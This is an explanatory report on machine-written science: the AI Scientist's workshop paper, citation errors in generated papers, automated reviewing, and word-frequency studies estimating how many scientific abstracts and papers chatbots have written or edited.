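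Unlike SCIgen's papers, the successful paper was based on real experiments. It reported that a method meant to help neural networks generalise had run into unexpected obstacles. The team checked the code and reviewed all three papers itself, and decided that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference. The system's common faults included undeveloped ideas, experimental errors, and code that did not implement the idea properly.

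The team's account, published in *Nature* in March 2026, adds evidence that the system's papers improve with newer language models, although the team's own Automated Reviewer scored the papers. The models in the published system date from 2024 and 2025, so a similar system could probably do better now than the workshop result suggests.

### Invented references and false claims

A language model can produce a reference as it does any other text, by predicting likely names, a title and a year, so the reference may look perfect even if no such work exists. The AI Scientist avoids much of this by looking papers up, but Lu and colleagues still list inaccurate citations among its faults. In one case, it credited the LSTM, the network behind StyleNet, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of the 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. Software can easily check whether a reference exists, but somebody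 has to read the cited paper to learn whether it supports the claim.

Polished writing can hide such errors. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) therefore scores machine-written papers separately for presentation and for false statements. It labelled 97 statements as major contradictions in papers written by GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which all write far better than SCIgen.

These weaknesses matter most when somebody wants to deceive. Paper mills, which sell ready-made papers to researchers, can now sell coherent text instead of gibberish. A chatbot can write up a medical trial that never took place, and the blind tests suggest that many reviewers would not notice from the abstract. Asking for the original data and code would be a better safeguard than looking for suspicious prose, though a determined fraudster can fake data too.

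### Reviewers' time

Even honest machine-written papers take up reviewers' time. Sakana AI submitted only three papers to avoid overburdening the workshop, but other users of such systems may not limit themselves. Automated reviewing could reduce reviewers' workload, and the Automated Reviewer seems about as good as people at predicting a conference's decisions. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier study.

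Although the Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers were equally accurate, they tended to make opposite errors. The program would have accepted 52% of the papers that the conference rejected, while the human reviewers made that mistake 17% of the time. The human reviewers more often than the program rejected papers that others had accepted. A conference that used this program to screen a large number of weak papers would accept about half of them.

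### Authorship, disclosure and responsibility

In early 2023, journals' first rules on chatbots ranged from banning all machine-written text to allowing it if authors disclosed it. Many journals refuse to list a chatbot as an author because it cannot take responsibility for mistakes. A person who signs a machine-written paper takes on that responsibility, including for any experiments and references that nobody has checked.

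Supporters of automated research reply that who writes up a result doesn't affect whether it is correct. Sakana AI favours disclosing which parts are machine-made, but asks whether reviewers should judge the science before learning its origin, to avoid prejudice. This argument works best when readers can check the result themselves, for example by rerunning the code. It is weaker for a clinical trial, because readers have to trust somebody's word that the patients existed.

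Disclosing a text's source may also make authors more careful. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants edited abstracts written by humans and by a chatbot, and reviewers then voted on whether to accept them. Participants who did not know the source changed the chatbot's abstracts less than the human ones, because they found them more readable. In interviews, participants said they felt more accountable when they knew the source, though knowing it had little effect on how much they edited the chatbot's abstracts.

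## Measuring machine-written prose in scientific abstracts

Wholly generated papers are probably much rarer than papers by real researchers who had a chatbot edit or draft some of the text. Many of these researchers don't disclose it, and AI-text detectors, which check one text at a time, miss many abstracts that a chatbot has reworked. But words that chatbots use unusually often have become more common across the scientific literature. Researchers can count these words to estimate how many papers contain text that a chatbot wrote or edited, without identifying any particular one.

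### Counting excess words

During the COVID-19 pandemic, statisticians estimated the death toll by comparing the number of deaths with the number they would have expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to words in 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. *Excess vocabulary* means words whose frequency after chatbots appeared exceeds what earlier trends predict. For each word, the researchers worked out

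- p, the share of 2024 abstracts that contained the word at least once
- q, the share they would expect in 2024 if the trend from 2021 to 2022 had continued
- the gap, p − q
- the ratio, p / q

They left 2023 out of the trend because chatbots might already have influenced it.

Suppose "pivotal" appeared in 1.8% of abstracts in 2021 and 2.0% in 2022. At that rate of increase, the expected frequency q for 2024 is 2.4%. If the word appeared in 7.4% of abstracts that year, the gap is 5 percentage points and the ratio is about 3.1. In a year with 100,000 abstracts, 7,400 would contain "pivotal", compared with an expected 2,400. Each abstract counts only once, however often it uses the word, so the surplus is 5,000 different abstracts. If chatbots alone caused the increase, researchers must have used them on at least 5,000 abstracts, or 5% of the total.

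The true share is probably much higher, because chatbots don't use "pivotal" in everything they write. If the word appeared in 20% of abstracts written or edited with chatbots and 2.4% of the others, about 28% of all abstracts would have involved chatbots.

The ratio is best for finding rare words, such as "delves", which was 28 times as common in 2024 as expected, and the gap is best for finding common ones, such as "potential", whose share of abstracts was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. Earlier surges had mostly involved nouns for new subjects, such as "ebola" in 2015 and "zika" in 2017. But in 2024, 379 of the 454 excess words were style words that could appear in a paper on any subject, and two thirds of those were verbs. Chatbots are a much better explanation for this change than a new disease, which would not make researchers write "showcasing" more often.

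To get a higher minimum, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rarer words had a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", had a gap of 13.4. Averaging the two, they estimated that chatbots had worked on at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024. The minimum was about 5% for Britain and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Some of that difference may come from editing, since native speakers may be better at noticing and removing a chatbot's odd word choices.

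### From a minimum to an estimate

The 13.5% is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2026 three researchers, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, published a method that gives much higher figures. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, treat the literature as a mixture of papers that chatbots have worked on and papers they haven't:

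p = (1 − b) × q + b × m

Here b is the share of papers that chatbots worked on, and m is the share of those papers that contain the marker word. Solving for b gives

b = (p − q) / (m − q)

Nobody knows m, but it can't be more than 1, so b must be at least (p − q) / (1 − q). In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The gap is 17 points, and the new formula raises the minimum to 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%.

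If the group of words is large enough, almost every chatbot-edited paper will contain at least one of them. Then m is close to 1, and the minimum is close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues tried groups of different sizes, discarded those with large statistical errors and kept the one that gave the highest result. On simulated data, this method came within 2 percentage points of the true share. They then applied it to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025.

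| Text | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The figure for abstracts in 2024 is more than twice the old minimum, mainly because the calculation changed. The figures for full papers are higher still because a paper counts even if a chatbot worked on only one part of it. When the researchers compared passages of equal length from December 2025, they estimated that chatbots had worked on 68% of Discussion passages and 32% of Methods passages.

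However, a large group of words makes the result sensitive to errors in the projected trend. At least one word from a group of 251 appeared in 83% of full papers in 2022 and in 95% in 2025. If the share would have stayed at 83% without chatbots, the formula gives 0.12 / 0.17, or 71%. If it would have risen to 87%, the result drops to 0.08 / 0.13, or 62%.

### Engineering and Korean journals

Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, used the older gap method on abstracts published by the American Society of Civil Engineers. They estimated that chatbots had influenced 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. These figures may be slightly too high because they measured the increase in marker words from the actual 2022 level, although many of the words were already becoming more common. They used long-term trends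 only to choose the words.

A stricter count included only abstracts with at least two common and two rare marker words. These made up 11.9% of abstracts in 2024 and 18.8% in 2025, and the same test wrongly flagged 1.5% of abstracts from 2022. By this count, chatbots had influenced 34.6% of abstracts in construction journals in 2025 but only 12.9% in geotechnical ones.

Chatbots also seem to have changed scientific writing in Korean, as Lee (2026) reports in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*. The Korean verb for "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of abstracts published from January to August 2026, four times the expected share. The phrase "beyond a mere X" rose from 0.12% of abstracts in 2019 to 4.93% in 2026, while a plain verb meaning "look into" fell to a quarter of its expected level. The English abstracts of the same articles began to change about a year before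 the Korean ones.

Lee applied both methods. Lee chose the marker words using half of the journals and measured them in the other half, so that words that had become more common by chance would not inflate the results.

| Period | Minimum from the gap | Mixture estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| 2025 | 20.6% | 41.9% |
| January to August 2026 | 33.0% | 72.1% |

The two 2026 figures differ so much because they use different formulas and different sets of words. The minimum uses 47 words, at least one of which appeared in 60.1% of abstracts, compared with an expected 27.0%. Dividing that 33-point gap by 1 − 0.27 alone raises the result to 45.3%. The mixture method also uses the group of words that makes this ratio as large as possible, which contains 114 words. At least one of these would have appeared in 69.5% of abstracts anyway. The gap is only about 22 points, but dividing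 it by 1 − 0.695 gives 72.1%.

The larger group misses fewer of the abstracts that chatbots worked on, but it depends more on the projection. Lee tested the method on years before ChatGPT, when the right answer was zero, and got results as high as 7.1%, so the 9.3% for 2024 is barely distinguishable from noise. The 72.1% is far above that level, but it relies on a projection four years ahead, and the tests projected at most three years ahead.

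The subjects of the papers may also have changed. Lee asked three language models to sort the 47 words into style and topic, and all three classed only 12 as style. Those 12 alone give a minimum of 14.7%. Some of the drop comes from using fewer words, but the true minimum for changes in style could be well below 33%.

### When the marker words change

All these estimates assume that, without chatbots, people's word choices would have followed the old trends. Authors who know that "delve" looks suspicious may delete it, which makes the estimate too low. A new model may also use different words from its predecessor, so an old list of markers misses much of its output. But people who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it, which makes the estimate too high.

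Some marker words have already become less common. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 terms in 1.25 million full papers from the publisher MDPI, and 30 of them declined between 2024 and 2025.

| Word | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| underscores | 0.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
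| enhance | 28.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

The decline of "delve" does not by itself show that researchers were giving up chatbots. Thelwall and Kousha also asked ChatGPT and Gemini for typical chatbot words. The suggestions included "moreover", "furthermore" and "thus", all of which had become less common since 2021.

An outdated list of marker words can be badly misleading. In Lee's data, a list of 33 well-known English markers, including "delve" and "tapestry", matched 41% of the English abstracts in 2025 but 32% in 2026. The share matching a newer set, including "foundational" and "merely", rose from 48.5% to 64% over the same period.

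New models can cause such a decline even if no author avoids the words. The Korean verb for "contribute" appeared in 77% of the abstracts that Lee generated with GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, but in only 5% or 6% of the abstracts generated with two OpenAI models from 2026. The share of published abstracts containing the verb fell from 11.9% in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026.

Holzwarth and colleagues used marker words from 2024 to measure papers from 2025, so they may have missed some papers edited with newer models. They think people's own vocabulary changes more slowly than chatbot editing changes a text. As a check, they cite a mid-2025 survey in which over 70% of respondents used a language model for help with writing, close to their estimate of 77% for full papers that year. But the survey included people outside academia, and chatbot users may have been more likely to answer it.

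### Polishing and drafting

The estimates count a paper whether a chatbot corrected its grammar or wrote most of it. Holzwarth and colleagues list a spring 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers, in which 28% reported using a chatbot to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. People may be less willing to admit to drafting with a chatbot, but the gap suggests that editing was more common at the time.

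Lee tested how much each use changes the vocabulary by giving several models real Korean abstracts from 2019 to polish or rewrite more freely. The models also wrote new abstracts of normal length from titles alone. The table shows how often at least one of the 47 marker words appeared.

| Abstracts | Share with a marker word |
|---|---|
| Originals from 2019 | 24% |
| Polished by a model | 26% to 35% |
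| Rewritten by a model | 40% to 48% |
| Drafted by a model from the title | 61% to 70% |
| Published in 2026 | 60% |

These shares can replace the unknown m in the formula. If every use of a chatbot were like the drafting test, the gap would imply that researchers had used chatbots on 77% to 97% of the 2026 abstracts (33 / (70 − 27) to 33 / (61 − 27)). If every use were polishing, even the highest share would give an impossible figure of over 400% (33 / (35 − 27)). Light editing of the kind Lee tested therefore can't explain the change in Korean abstracts.

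This doesn't prove that most Korean researchers now have chatbots draft their abstracts. Each test used at most 100 abstracts, and other models or instructions might add more marker words while polishing. The word for "structural" also rose from about 2% to 15% of published abstracts, although no model in Lee's tests used it in more than 6%. Other software may be responsible, or Korean researchers may have started to prefer the word themselves. If they did, changes in their own word choice may also explain some of the other increases.

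### How much of scientific writing has changed?

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (November 2026), a study of 2.5 million full papers in five disciplines. They checked 14,484 common English words for a change of trend after 2022 and found that 1,066 had changed: 796 had surged, 71 had risen and then dropped, and 199 had declined. They call this negligible beside the tens of millions of different words in the papers.

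That comparison makes the change look smaller than it is. Most of those tens of millions must be names, technical codes and misspellings, since English has far fewer ordinary words. Of the common words the researchers tested, about 7% changed. That share is compatible with the high estimates for papers, because a few hundred words can appear in almost every paper.

The evidence on other features is stronger. The trend in word variety in full papers did not change significantly in any of the five disciplines, and computer science papers began adopting a standard set of sections long before ChatGPT. The range of topics stayed steady in physics and mathematics. It was already narrowing in computer science before 2022, and much of the apparent narrowing in biomedicine came from standard notices about licences and authors' contributions. If researchers mostly use chatbots to write up work they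 have already done, their topics shouldn't change much.

Abstracts have changed in more than vocabulary. Sanger and Maurer found that the engineering abstracts that met their stricter test used a greater variety of words and required a higher reading level than the rest, but contained fewer cautious words such as "might" and "possibly". If a chatbot removes a "might" that the author needed, a tentative result becomes a firm claim. Sanger and Maurer did not check whether the research justified the missing caution, so these abstracts may be overconfident or just more direct.

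### Second-language writers and the value of fluency

Researchers who have to publish in English as a second language have the most to gain from chatbots. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that researchers used chatbots on 37% of the 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of those from elsewhere. South Korea had the highest figure, at 85%, and Britain the lowest, at 28%. Thelwall and Kousha welcome chatbots for translation and polishing because having to write in English has long kept some researchers from publishing. They suggest that fields where few researchers use chatbots may need better tools, for example to translate papers with complex formulas.

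The same data show prose becoming more alike. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of the 251 marker words, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the figures were 96% and 95%. This is progress for researchers whose papers used to draw complaints about their English. But researchers around the world are also adopting the vocabulary of a few companies' products. Holzwarth and colleagues worry that their reasoning may become more uniform too, though word counts cannot show whether that has happened.

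Holzwarth and colleagues also warn that authors who only proofread a chatbot's text may overlook weak arguments that they would have noticed while writing. The risk is greater when a chatbot writes the draft than when it polishes an author's own full draft, because the author has already had to work through the argument to write it.

Reviewers can also learn less from good prose than they used to. Clear, careful writing once suggested careful research, though judging papers this way was always unfair to good scientists who wrote poor English. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*, a 2026 review, warns against mistaking fluency for scientific value and cites a study in which ChatGPT's medical abstracts were more readable than the originals but worse overall. The review adds that chatbots increase the amount of text that looks publishable.

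On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, introduced a cap of two papers a month per submitter, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to *Times Higher Education*'s *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). They might have risen further without the cap, which affects only people who would otherwise have submitted more than two papers.
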